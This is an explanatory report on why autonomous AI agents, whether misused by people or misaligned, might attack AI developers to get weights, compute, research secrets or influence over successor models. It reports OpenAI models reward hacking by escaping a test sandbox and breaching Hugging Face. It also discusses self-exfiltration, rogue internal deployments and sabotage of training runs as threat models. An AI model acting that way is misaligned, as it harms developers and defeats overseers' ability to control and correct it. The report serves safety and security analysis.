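# AI developers as targets of attacks by autonomous AI agents

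## What do AI developers hold that an attacker would want?

OpenAI (2026) disclosed that several of its models broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026 while being tested for hacking skill. The models were trying to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) had already attributed the whole intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system, which reached some internal datasets and several credentials.

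An AI agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a browser. Agents can now carry out long cyberattacks with little or no human direction, and AI developers are among the possible targets. The most valuable targets are probably frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose models are among the most advanced. They hold three assets that an attacker might want: model weights, compute and research secrets. These assets differ considerably in what a thief could do with them and what else the thief would need.

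### Model weights

Weights are the numbers that training produces and that make up a model. They are stored in files, and anyone with the files and enough hardware can run the model. In its study of how to protect weights, the American policy research institute RAND (2024) calls them the "crown jewels" of an AI company because they are the product of the computing power, training data and improvements to the training method that the company pays for. Copying weights out of the developer's systems without permission is called weight exfiltration.

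RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both released in 2023. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses data from the research group Epoch AI to track the record cost of a training run over time. He finds that it has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4, to hundreds of millions of dollars.

These sums leave out most of the expense, because a company also pays for many experiments before the final training run and for training models it never releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, only about a tenth of it on the final runs behind released models. The Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax, whose budgets were less than a twentieth of OpenAI's, spent about 12 and 23 per cent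 of theirs, respectively, on final runs. Epoch AI projected that OpenAI's R&D compute spending would reach about $9 billion in 2025. A thief who copies a finished model's weights gets the product of all this spending.

Stealing a model also lets the attacker use it without the developer's supervision. A developer that rents out a model can monitor how customers use it and cut off their access, but it can do neither with a stolen copy. The thief can run that copy without restrictions and train it further for other purposes.

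RAND names only two things that the thief would still need, the model's architecture and the compute to run it. The architecture is the structure that exists before training begins, and the thief might infer it from the weights. In 2024 RAND put the cost of compute at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), but that figure assumes the thief already has the right machines. The weights of the largest models took up terabytes even then, far more than an ordinary computer can load, so the thief needs data-centre chips or a way to rent them without raising suspicion.

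A stolen model also becomes outdated quickly. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, someone who steals a model to save money has at most a year before most of the saving disappears. The falling cost matters less to someone who wants a capability that developers refuse to sell or sell only under supervision. For that person, the stolen model keeps its value until a model of similar ability is released with open weights. After that, as RAND points out, guarding particular copies serves no purpose.

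### Compute

Compute means the chips and data centres on which developers train and run their models. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is a rate of close to $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in 2023.

Chips can't be copied over a network, so an attacker who wants a developer's compute has to run programs on the owner's machines until the owner notices and stops them. The obvious thing to run is AI. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* includes an October 2026 estimate that the memory shipped with AI chips worldwide through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million agents at once if they use frontier models, and billions if they use efficient open ones. Any one developer controls only a fraction of that memory, but even a small fraction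 of a large developer's machines could run a great many agents.

Such machines are hard to get by other means. Trade data suggest that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. People who go to that trouble for hardware might also be interested in hardware they can access remotely.

An attacker who steals compute cannot count on keeping it. The machines stay in the owner's building and run on the owner's electricity, and a large unauthorised job competes with the company's own work for the same chips, which gives staff a reason to look for it. The attacker also needs a model worth running, so compute and weights are worth much more together than apart. A developer's own data centres already hold both. Researchers call copies of a model that run without their developer's authorisation or oversight a rogue deployment,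 and one inside the company would not require anyone to steal weights or smuggle chips.

### Research secrets

The last asset is knowledge, in the form of unpublished training methods, code and experimental results. The RAND study *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines most of this knowledge under the name "algorithmic insights", which it defines as techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Some concern a model's design and main training. One example is the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Others apply after the main training. The best known of these is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to steer a model towards answers they prefer. Still others make finished models cheaper to run or better at using tools.

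Budget figures give a rough idea of what these secrets are worth. If a tenth of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024 went to final training runs, some $4.5 billion went to everything else, and much of that paid for finding out what works. That figure excludes salaries. In an earlier study of models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, Epoch AI found that research staff accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of development costs.

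The return on this spending has been large. Between 2012 and 2023, the compute that a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. That is a gain of about 2.8 times a year (2^(12/8)), which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues round to threefold. Roughly speaking, a developer whose methods are a year ahead of a rival's can train an equally good model with about a third of the compute. The figure describes progress across the whole field, including published methods, so it is a poor guide to what any single company's secrets are worth.

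A stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterward, whereas stolen weights provide only one model. For this reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some insights more strategically valuable than any single model. They give the example of human feedback training. Someone who stole the technique before its publication would not have immediately gained a working model, but could have made each later model markedly more useful.

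To use the secret, a thief must be able to train models, which takes compute, data and skilled engineers. The Chinese company DeepSeek still needed a large cluster, even though its V3 and R1 models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks after training on roughly a tenth of the compute, partly thanks to better methods. DeepSeek reported $5.6 million for the compute in V3's final run, a figure that excludes earlier research, and outside analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. A thief without a large cluster could sell the secret to somebody who has one, so rival companies and states are the likely final buyers.

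It is unclear how much money the secrets would save such a customer. Denain and Wu reason that a company behind the frontier can skip many experiments once it learns which ideas work, so it should spend a larger share of its research compute on final runs. MiniMax's share fits this prediction but Z.ai's doesn't, and a sample of three companies is too small to settle the question. Companies behind the frontier also learn a lot without stealing anything, from publications, rumours and studying how rival models behave.

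Secrets are harder to guard than weights. Moving a terabyte of weights takes time and shows up in network traffic, whereas some of the field's most important ideas fit into a few sentences. These ideas are spread across code, documents, chat messages and the memories of everyone who works with them. The weights can also reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

### Hosts and suppliers

Not every AI company holds all of this. Security Affairs' *AI Agents Turned Into Attackers* describes Hugging Face as a platform on which developers build, share and deploy models. Many of those models are public and anyone can download them, so an attacker would break in for private datasets, the credentials that give one service access to another, or the chance to alter a model that many people will later download. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models. The OpenAI models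 were after test answers, which are not usually listed among an AI company's most valuable assets.

Developers also depend on companies that sell them data, software and equipment, and RAND treats these suppliers as a way into the developer. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that attacks through software suppliers were feasible for attackers at every skill level. So a break-in at a host or supplier can matter to a frontier developer even when the victim has no valuable weights. But such a break-in is much weaker evidence about whether an attacker could reach the frontier developer's own weights.

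### Three kinds of attacker

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) distinguishes the risks of people using AI maliciously from the risks of AI malfunctioning, and it counts loss of control as a malfunction. Attacks on AI developers can be divided the same way, and then further by where the agent starts.

- **A person using an agent.** The agent does what someone with harmful aims tells it to do. This is a misused agent, and the motive is the person's.
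- **A misaligned agent outside the target.** The agent acts against the intentions of both its developer and its user, and attacks a company where it has no legitimate access.
- **A misaligned agent inside the target.** The company has put the agent to work and given it insider-like access, meaning credentials and permissions similar to an employee's.

In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) use the term "AI self-attacks" for a model's attacks on the infrastructure that hosts it. They asked leaders in industry, government and civil society which security work would be most cost-effective, and the study of such attacks came fifth. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for firms that sell AI security, so the ranking deserves a little caution.

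One agent can belong to two of these kinds at once. The OpenAI models began in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from reaching other systems. They crossed part of OpenAI's research network before they reached Hugging Face, so they were inside agents for OpenAI and outside agents for Hugging Face.

What an attacker needs depends on where it starts. A state that uses agents to steal weights may already have data centres to run the stolen model. An outside agent acting for itself has to find hardware before it can use the weights. An agent working inside a developer already runs on the company's chips and may routinely read its code. It could also attempt self-exfiltration, which means copying its own weights out, but it would then need to find hardware elsewhere to run them.

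### RAND's scales of attackers and defences

Deciding how strong a defence needs to be requires some measure of the attacker. In 2024, RAND proposed two scales that much of the later discussion relies on. Operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) ranks attackers by the resources behind a single operation. Security levels (SL1 to SL5) rank defences by the class of attacker they should stop.

| Level | Attackers (OC) | Resources for one operation | Aim of the defence (SL) |
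|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person with limited security expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Likely to stop amateur attempts |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Likely to stop most such attempts |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have far fewer resources but start with access | Likely to stop syndicates and insiders |
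| 4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources such as legal cover | Likely to stop most of these operations |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | Could plausibly claim to stop most of these operations |

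Each class of attacker has the abilities of those below it, and the boundaries between classes are thresholds on a continuum. A company can protect different assets at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the same classes to research secrets and give the example of a developer that protects its weights at level 4 and its secrets at level 2.

RAND built the scales for human attackers, and their units of people, months and dollars suit agents poorly. The system that broke into Hugging Face took tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), and it is unclear how many professionals that should count as. The dollar limits also go out of date, because the same budget buys far more AI work each year.

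Insiders are the hardest category to apply to AI agents. RAND put them in OC3 beside the criminal syndicates because robust protection against either takes a similar investment. It assumed that an insider has limited means and that a syndicate, though better equipped, starts without access. An agent working inside a developer could have both an employee's permissions and the hacking skill of a professional team, and the table has no row for that combination.

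## Why might a misaligned agent target an AI developer?

A misaligned agent has no human sponsor whose motive would explain an attack, and developers cannot reliably determine the agent's own aims. The best-known way around this is to ask what would be useful to an agent regardless of its aims.

### The argument from instrumental goals

Stephen Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they would be present unless designers explicitly counteracted them.

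Most later writers discuss the version of the argument that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He starts from the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake, even one as odd as calculating the decimals of pi forever. He then argues that some intermediate goals help with almost every final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. This is the instrumental convergence thesis. His examples are staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, thinking better, and having better technology and more resources. A system that calculates pi will get through more decimals if it keeps running, if nobody gives it a different goal and if it has more computers.

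None of this requires an agent to value survival or wealth for its own sake, which is why Bostrom dislikes the word "drive". He points out that people have no drive to file tax returns but do so because failing to would get in the way of other things they care about. The final goal can also be modest. An agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to check and recheck that there were 32, provided that acquiring them had no downside for the agent.

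An AI developer has much of what is on Bostrom's list. Its data centres are resources, and its models and methods can help an agent think better. Its staff also decide whether an agent built there keeps running and what goals it has.

But Bostrom attaches conditions that shorter versions of the argument often omit. Acquiring resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that has no easy way to do it or that competes with others of similar power. An agent that can get reliable expert advice may have little need to become more intelligent itself. He also thinks we can predict only an agent's intermediate goals, not the particular actions it would take to reach them. So even if he is right, we can't conclude whether an agent would target AI developers without comparing the effort and risk of attacking one with those of the alternatives.

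### How strong is the tendency?

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow examines what we could predict about a superintelligent agent's choices if we knew nothing about its aims. He represents this ignorance by giving every possible outcome a random value. The values all have the same average, are as likely to fall above it as below it, and are independent of one another. The agent chooses the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the outcomes' values weighted by their probabilities. Gallow proves that, for any two options, such an agent is as likely to prefer one as the other, even if one is to seize a data centre and the other is to carry on working.

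When there are three or more options, the agent leans slightly towards those that leave less to chance. If the random values follow a normal distribution, the spread of an option's expected value is proportional to √(p₁² + p₂² + …), where the p's are the probabilities of its possible outcomes. This square root is 1 for an option with one certain outcome and about 0.71 for a coin toss between two outcomes. An option with a wider spread is more likely to be the best available (and also the worst), so the agent chooses it more often. In Gallow's illustration, the agent picks three options of differing spread with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

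Gallow also finds a leaning towards keeping present desires and another towards options that leave more choices for later. He finds none towards survival, resources, technology or better cognition as such.

The lean towards certainty would count slightly against breaking into a well-defended company, because the outcome is so uncertain. The lean towards later choices could encourage or discourage an attempt, because a successful theft opens up many options and a failed one may end with the agent's shutdown. This second lean can even favour reckless choices. Gallow imagines an agent that faces a new decision each time it survives a round of Russian roulette. All else equal, that agent is more likely to play the first round than to take a safe option that ends the game.

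Gallow's other complaint, which doesn't depend on the mathematics, is that something can be useful to have and still not be worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him with his aims, but he won't try to become one, because he would rather spend his time on other things and would probably fail.

David Thorstad (2026) builds on this complaint in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He argues that even if power would help almost any agent reach its goals, it doesn't follow that most agents will pursue power, let alone far enough to permanently disempower humanity. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states, which seek power without destroying every competitor.

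Thorstad disputes the claim that AI threatens human existence, but a break-in at a company requires much less than that, only an agent willing to rob a bank. He doubts that agents will be so badly misaligned, partly because language models understand moral reasons well. When he told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that its sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, it refused to consider giving everyone tumours for the sake of research. But a model's answer in a conversation is weak evidence of what it will do during a long task with tools. Later OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face to get test answers. This was reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task by a route its designers did not intend. It suggests that developers can't assume an agent will show restraint, even when it has little to gain.

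### What survives the objection

Gallow's result depends heavily on the assumption that the value of one outcome gives no clue to the value of another. This assumption fails for most aims one can think of. An agent that aims to compute more decimals of pi, for example, will rate nearly every future in which it has more computers above the matching future in which it has fewer. If similar outcomes have similar values, resources and continued operation again look useful for many aims, though how useful depends on which aims are likely. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which itself draws on the convergence argument, acknowledges that the size of the effect is an open question.

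In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes, and of probability distributions over outcomes, that it can bring about from its current position. If one position offers every option that another does and some extra ones, an agent with random goals is at least as likely to choose the position with more options, because extra options never lower the best result it can achieve. Tarsney calls this a grain of truth in the claim that agents will pursue power by default.

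In many real choices, which option gives an agent more power depends on its goals. An example adapted from Tarsney's proof has four possible outcomes. The agent can either rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely, or raise the chance of one outcome to a half, leaving the other three at a sixth each. An agent that is content with any of three outcomes does best to rule out the fourth. An agent that values only one does best to raise its chance to a half, because ruling out another would raise it only to a third.

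An agent that is content with most of the likely outcomes has little reason to gamble on attacking a developer, but one that gets almost nothing it values from its present position might attack even at poor odds. Tarsney thinks that instrumental goals predict behaviour better when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. He thinks they may predict rather little in a world with many powerful actors, where seeking power is risky. Stealing one company's weights or chips would leave an agent far short of near-absolute power as long as there are several such companies and governments that can act against a thief.

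Developers train real agents to complete tasks, so many misaligned aims will probably be distortions of those tasks rather than random. Gallow sets this aside for the sake of argument, but it seems important here. It weakens the case for vast ambitions. In Gallow's example, an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the milk by stopping to hoard resources. Training on tasks also makes some smaller thefts more likely, since an agent that works on computing tasks will often have a use for more chips, more credentials or a better model.

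Nathaniel Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024) that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. To predict whether an agent would target a developer, we need to consider whether an attack would serve its goal better than its other options. Suppose an agent has a one-in-ten chance of stealing a developer's model, and failure means shutdown. If it could instead download a free model at no risk, the stolen model would have to be worth more than ten times as much to it to justify the attempt.

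### Model weights

An agent might take a stronger model's weights to increase its abilities, or its own weights to stay in operation.

An agent that wants greater ability has easier options than stealing a developer's model weights. It could download an open-weight model, which is available to anyone, or pay for access to a leading model through its developer's API, the interface through which outside software sends requests. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems beyond human control, argues that weight theft is becoming less of a concern and agents' use of API access more of one, because more of a model's ability now comes from the computing it does while working on an answer. This is persuasive for an agent that only needs good answers, but less so for one that needs something the provider refuses to supply or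 expects the provider to cut it off. A developer becomes the better target only if open-weight models aren't good enough, paid access is unavailable or unreliable, and the agent has somewhere to run what it steals.

An agent that wants to exfiltrate its own weights has no obvious alternative to targeting its developer. Unless the model is already open-weight, only the developer and perhaps a few cloud partners have copies. However, Bostrom notes that software agents may have little reason to preserve themselves as a particular program, since they can make duplicates and move between machines. Any capable system that keeps pursuing the agent's final goal would help achieve it, so the agent might use a different model that it has instructed or trained to pursue that goal, if it could trust the result.

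To have a motive for self-exfiltration, an agent must also have a goal that extends beyond its current task and some expectation that the developer will shut it down or retrain it. The milk-delivery agent, for example, has no use for a copy of itself after the milk arrives.

### Compute

More compute would let an agent run faster, for longer or in more copies, and nearly any large task benefits from one of these. But an agent can instead rent compute or steal it from someone less careful than a frontier developer.

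A March 2026 report on highly autonomous cyber-capable agents considers how such agents might sustain themselves. It defines them as systems that could attack well-defended networks for weeks or months without supervision, with at least the ability of a criminal syndicate (OC3 on RAND's scale). It extends the trend in how long a task agents can complete, and gives 2028 to 2030 as a reasonable guess for when these systems become feasible. The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 suggests that this guess is late, although a weekend's attack on one company falls short of the months-long campaigns the report describes.

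In the report's less alarming scenario, escaped agents are a persistent nuisance. They take over unprotected computing clusters, and the authorities keep their numbers down much as they do with cybercriminals. An agent in that position has good reason to target the owner with the weakest security. It needs data-centre chips, but smaller cloud companies and universities have those too.

A frontier developer's chips are worth the extra risk in two situations: when the agent needs an enormous amount of compute in one place, as it would to train a large model, and when it already works at the developer. In the second situation, the developer's machines may be the easiest for it to use.

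### Research secrets

Unpublished methods could make an agent more capable, but without a training cluster it would have to sell most of them to somebody who has one. The March 2026 report treats partnerships between escaped agents and governments as highly speculative. The agent would need diplomatic skills well beyond the hacking ability the report assumes as a minimum, and most governments would be extremely wary of it. The agent might have to pose as a human group.

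Published research is free, and open-weight models already incorporate much of what the field knows. Attacking a developer to steal a secret method is therefore worthwhile only if the method would greatly help an agent with modest hardware. Some methods for making finished models cheaper to run, or better at using tools, might qualify. The report identifies continual learning, which means updating a model as it works instead of training a new one from scratch, as a more worrying possibility. Today's methods tend to make a model forget some of what it knew. If a developer found a much better method and kept it secret, an escaped agent that stole it could improve itself without paying for a frontier training run.

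### Influence over the next model

An agent that could shape a developer's next model might get a more capable successor with the same goals, trained at the company's expense. This would be a motive only if agents have reason to preserve their goals.

Goal preservation is the one item on Bostrom's list that Gallow largely accepts. He considers an agent that can either keep its desires and then choose between two outcomes, or change its desires and so commit itself to one of those outcomes. Keeping its desires gives it the better of two random values, while changing them gives it a single random value. If all three values come from the same distribution, keeping its desires is the better option two times in three. This is a simple case, and Gallow does not claim that the result holds for every decision.

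*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. On this account, an agent must take the means to the goals it has, but an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so violates no requirement. If this is right, a perfectly rational agent could let its developer retrain it. However, training might produce an agent that resists changes to its goals whether or not rationality demands it.

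An agent that wants a successor that shares its goals could try to train one itself. The March 2026 report estimates that training a leading model costs roughly $100 million to $1 billion. The agent would also need data and sophisticated engineering. Experiments would add to the cost, although the agent could skip many of them by copying known methods. It would have to do all of this without attracting enough attention to be stopped.

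The agent would also face its own alignment problem. Human developers can't be sure that a new model will have the goals they intend, and an agent training a successor would be in much the same position. It could use all its resources to train a more capable system that worked against it. The report concludes that training a more capable successor outside a company seems implausible with existing methods.

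According to the report, an agent may find it more practical to intrude on a project that a company or government already runs, because it then wouldn't have to gather the compute itself. This would work only if the project were relatively insecure. The report's example is an agent at OC4, the level of leading state-backed groups, facing a company whose protections fall short of SL4. The report's minimum is lower, at OC3, so the first agents to meet its definition might not be able to do this to a company with good defences.

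An agent that breaks into an AI developer's systems and interferes in a training run has less control than it would over a run of its own, and staff may test the model, notice that something is wrong and start again. So the agent needs not only poor security but also a way to make a change that has the intended effect and lasts. An agent that already helps to build the next model is much better placed to do this than an intruder. Anthropic includes interference with future models among the risk pathways it assesses for its own systems.

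An escaped agent could improve without the expense of training a new frontier model, for example by running more copies of itself, giving them better tools or further training an existing model. Companies can do the same with far greater resources. The report tentatively concludes that an escaped agent is likely to reach highly destructive abilities before anyone else only under particular conditions, and the critical one is that companies have slowed or paused their own work. A pause would therefore make these modest improvements more valuable to an escaped agent. It would also leave fewer new training runs for the agent to interfere with.

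### Weakening a rival or defender

A misaligned agent might target an AI developer because the developer could threaten the agent or its goals. Bostrom argues that an agent will often have an instrumental reason to eliminate such threats. Developers can shut down or retrain their own models, withdraw access from customers, and build defensive systems that look for intruders. They might also train other agents whose aims conflict with the misaligned agent's.

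Seeking power does not always mean weakening others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would all go along with any suggestion. Each has complete power over the toppings, so nobody gains by weakening anyone else. But when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, whether one gets its way depends partly on whether another can stop it. A misaligned agent and its developer are in that position by definition, at least where their aims conflict.

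A misaligned agent is usually better off avoiding the developer than attacking it, because an attack would alert people that there is something to look for. According to the March 2026 report, serious sabotage could slow companies down and narrow their lead over an escaped agent, but it would probably also bring closer scrutiny and stronger efforts to disrupt such agents. There are also several frontier developers, so damaging one would leave the others free to respond.

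A misaligned agent has most reason to attack an AI developer if a single developer is blocking its goal, the agent can't easily avoid that developer, and the damage would last long enough to matter. The agent must also be able to do without the developer. Bollinger and colleagues observe that frontier-level agents depend on a small number of cloud providers for every step of their reasoning. An agent that runs on its developer's servers could shut itself down by disabling them.

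## Why would people send agents against AI developers?

People who attack AI developers want many of the things that a misaligned agent might want, but they leave better evidence of their motives, such as ransom demands, pitches to investors and, in a few cases, court proceedings. Most of this evidence concerns rival companies and criminals. States' motives are harder to establish, and much of the discussion of them rests on strategic argument.

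### Rival companies

A competitor's most obvious reason to steal a model is to avoid the cost of training one. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, calls having the weights "functionally equivalent" to having trained the model. That is true for someone who only wants to use the model, but less so for a company that wants to build the next one, because the weights come without the code, data and experimental results that the developer would draw on. A company that openly sells a stolen model also risks the developer recognising it. Research secrets may therefore suit a competitor better, since it can use them without revealing them.

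The best-documented theft from an AI developer was of trade secrets. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, software engineer Linwei Ding copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material from Google's network between about May 2022 and April 2023. The trade secrets concerned Google's AI chips, network cards and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer, rather than model weights. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

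In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions in August because the prosecution had too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). In September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, but the US State Department sanctioned his business network in October, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The sanctions cover five entities (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five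 Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes Chhabria calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Ding nevertheless succeeded in copying documents for most of a year, and he still had them when he resigned in December 2023. He did not need an agent, because Google had already given him access. The case also shows how hard it can be to tell a competitor's theft from a state's. Ding had applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai and written that he wanted to help China catch up in computing infrastructure. The jury accepted this kind of evidence as proof of espionage, but the judge did not.

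A competitor can also get some of a model's abilities without breaking in, by training its own model on the other model's answers. This is called distillation, and developers routinely use it on their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its model Claude without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The accounts broke Anthropic's terms of service and regional restrictions, but Fortune (2026) raised the question of where theft ends and standard industry practice begins.

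Distillation produces a model that imitates part of the original, whereas stealing the weights gives the thief the original itself. The distiller needs a decent model to start from and the compute to train it. The distiller also has to send every question to the developer, who can look for suspicious patterns and ban the accounts.

Unauthorised distillation has grown since February. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, over nine times the February total for three companies. These attributions deserve some caution because Anthropic made them itself and competes with the companies it accuses, although it publishes considerable detail about each campaign.

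If imitation is this easy, a competitor has less reason to steal a model's weights, but only if it can query the model it wants. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which are not open to the general public. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, tried to distil the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model. It gave up after Fable's safeguards degraded the results, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model. Stealing weights therefore has a greater advantage over distillation when developers withhold or restrict their strongest models.

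### Criminals

Criminals mostly look for things they can sell or use immediately. At AI companies and their customers, one such thing is an API key, the credential that identifies a paying customer's software to the provider. Thieves can resell a key or use it to run their own work at the owner's expense and under the owner's name. Using a stolen key is a much easier way to steal compute than taking over a data centre.

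Anthropic describes an activist hacker who ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks using only stolen keys. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment not to leak it, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In all these cases, the thieves took the keys from Anthropic's customers and did not enter Anthropic's systems.

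Extortion is another motive. ShinyHunters affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider and posted it on a public website to pressure the company into paying a ransom. A Russian-speaking group that Anthropic calls GTG-50020 took about 26 gigabytes from another company and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. Anthropic does not describe either victim as an AI developer. A frontier developer would arguably be easier to pressure, since it could not take back its weights once they were public. But the criminals would have to get the weights first, and a developer that paid would be relying on their promise to delete every copy.

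After attacking hotel booking and financial technology platforms, GTG-50020 turned to the AI industry. It stole keys for several AI providers from one AI vendor, then attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. Its stated goal was access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen routes to the model, and all of them failed. This is the clearest case so far of criminals using AI agents against AI companies because they were AI companies, although Anthropic does not say how many of the thirty develop their own models.

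Anthropic does not say why the group wanted an unreleased model. The group may have wanted to resell it, or to use it as a better hacking tool with fewer safeguards. The hackers in Anthropic's September account all used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and none used Fable or Mythos, which have stronger protections against this kind of misuse. Safeguards may have kept them away from the best models, though price and availability could also explain it. Stealing the weights would be a way around those safeguards.

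### States

A state can have the same reasons as a company for stealing weights or secrets. It may also want a model that no foreign company can monitor or switch off. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which used Claude to attack roughly 30 organisations and succeeded against a handful. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025 and over the next ten days banned the accounts it found and notified victims. The group could have avoided Anthropic's monitoring and bans by running a stolen copy of the model, or a good enough open-weight model, on its own machines.

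Anthropic does not identify any AI developer among the targets. It lists major technology corporations, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour, lists the same sectors. The technology corporations could include an AI developer. But although the campaign is evidence about how states use agents, it doesn't show that they have used them against AI developers.

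A state might also attack a developer to slow it down. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known argument for expecting this. A state that built superintelligence first, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might gain a decisive advantage even over rivals with nuclear weapons. If that state lost control of the system instead, its rivals would also be in danger. The paper argues that rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project before it succeeds, whichever outcome they expect. They could do so with anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, because a large AI project is much easier to damage than to protect.

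Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance before it succeeded. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers, and they hope that the threat alone will deter such bids.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) objects that this is stable only under conditions that may not last. States must be able to see a rival's progress and damage its project. Both are probably possible while frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but that could change. The security condition is even harder to meet, because security must be strong enough to keep the technology from criminals and other non-state groups, yet weak enough for rival governments to monitor and damage the project. On RAND's scale,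 a project would have to stop attackers at OC3 while remaining vulnerable to those at OC4 or OC5. Agents that give criminals some of a state's abilities would narrow that gap and might close it.

Other critics doubt that MAIM would produce a stable balance. *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* argues that MAIM has no Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no party can gain by changing only its own, and that its uncertainty makes miscalculation more likely. Replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that states will have the impulse to sabotage anyway, and that the right stabilising measures could turn it into deterrence.

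These objections should not reassure developers much. They mainly challenge the claim that the threat of sabotage would keep the peace. Governments would still have much the same temptation to commit sabotage, and an attack is one way deterrence could fail. Still, Hendrycks and colleagues base their prediction on incentives, not on a record of such attacks. Governments might be more cautious than the prediction implies, particularly if they fear retaliation against their own projects.

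### What an agent changes for the attacker

None of these motives depends on AI agents, but agents reduce the human work needed to act on them. In the 2025 espionage campaign, human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from reconnaissance to a break-in and the choice of which data to take. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. It bases the figure on the volume and pattern of requests and does not publish the underlying data.

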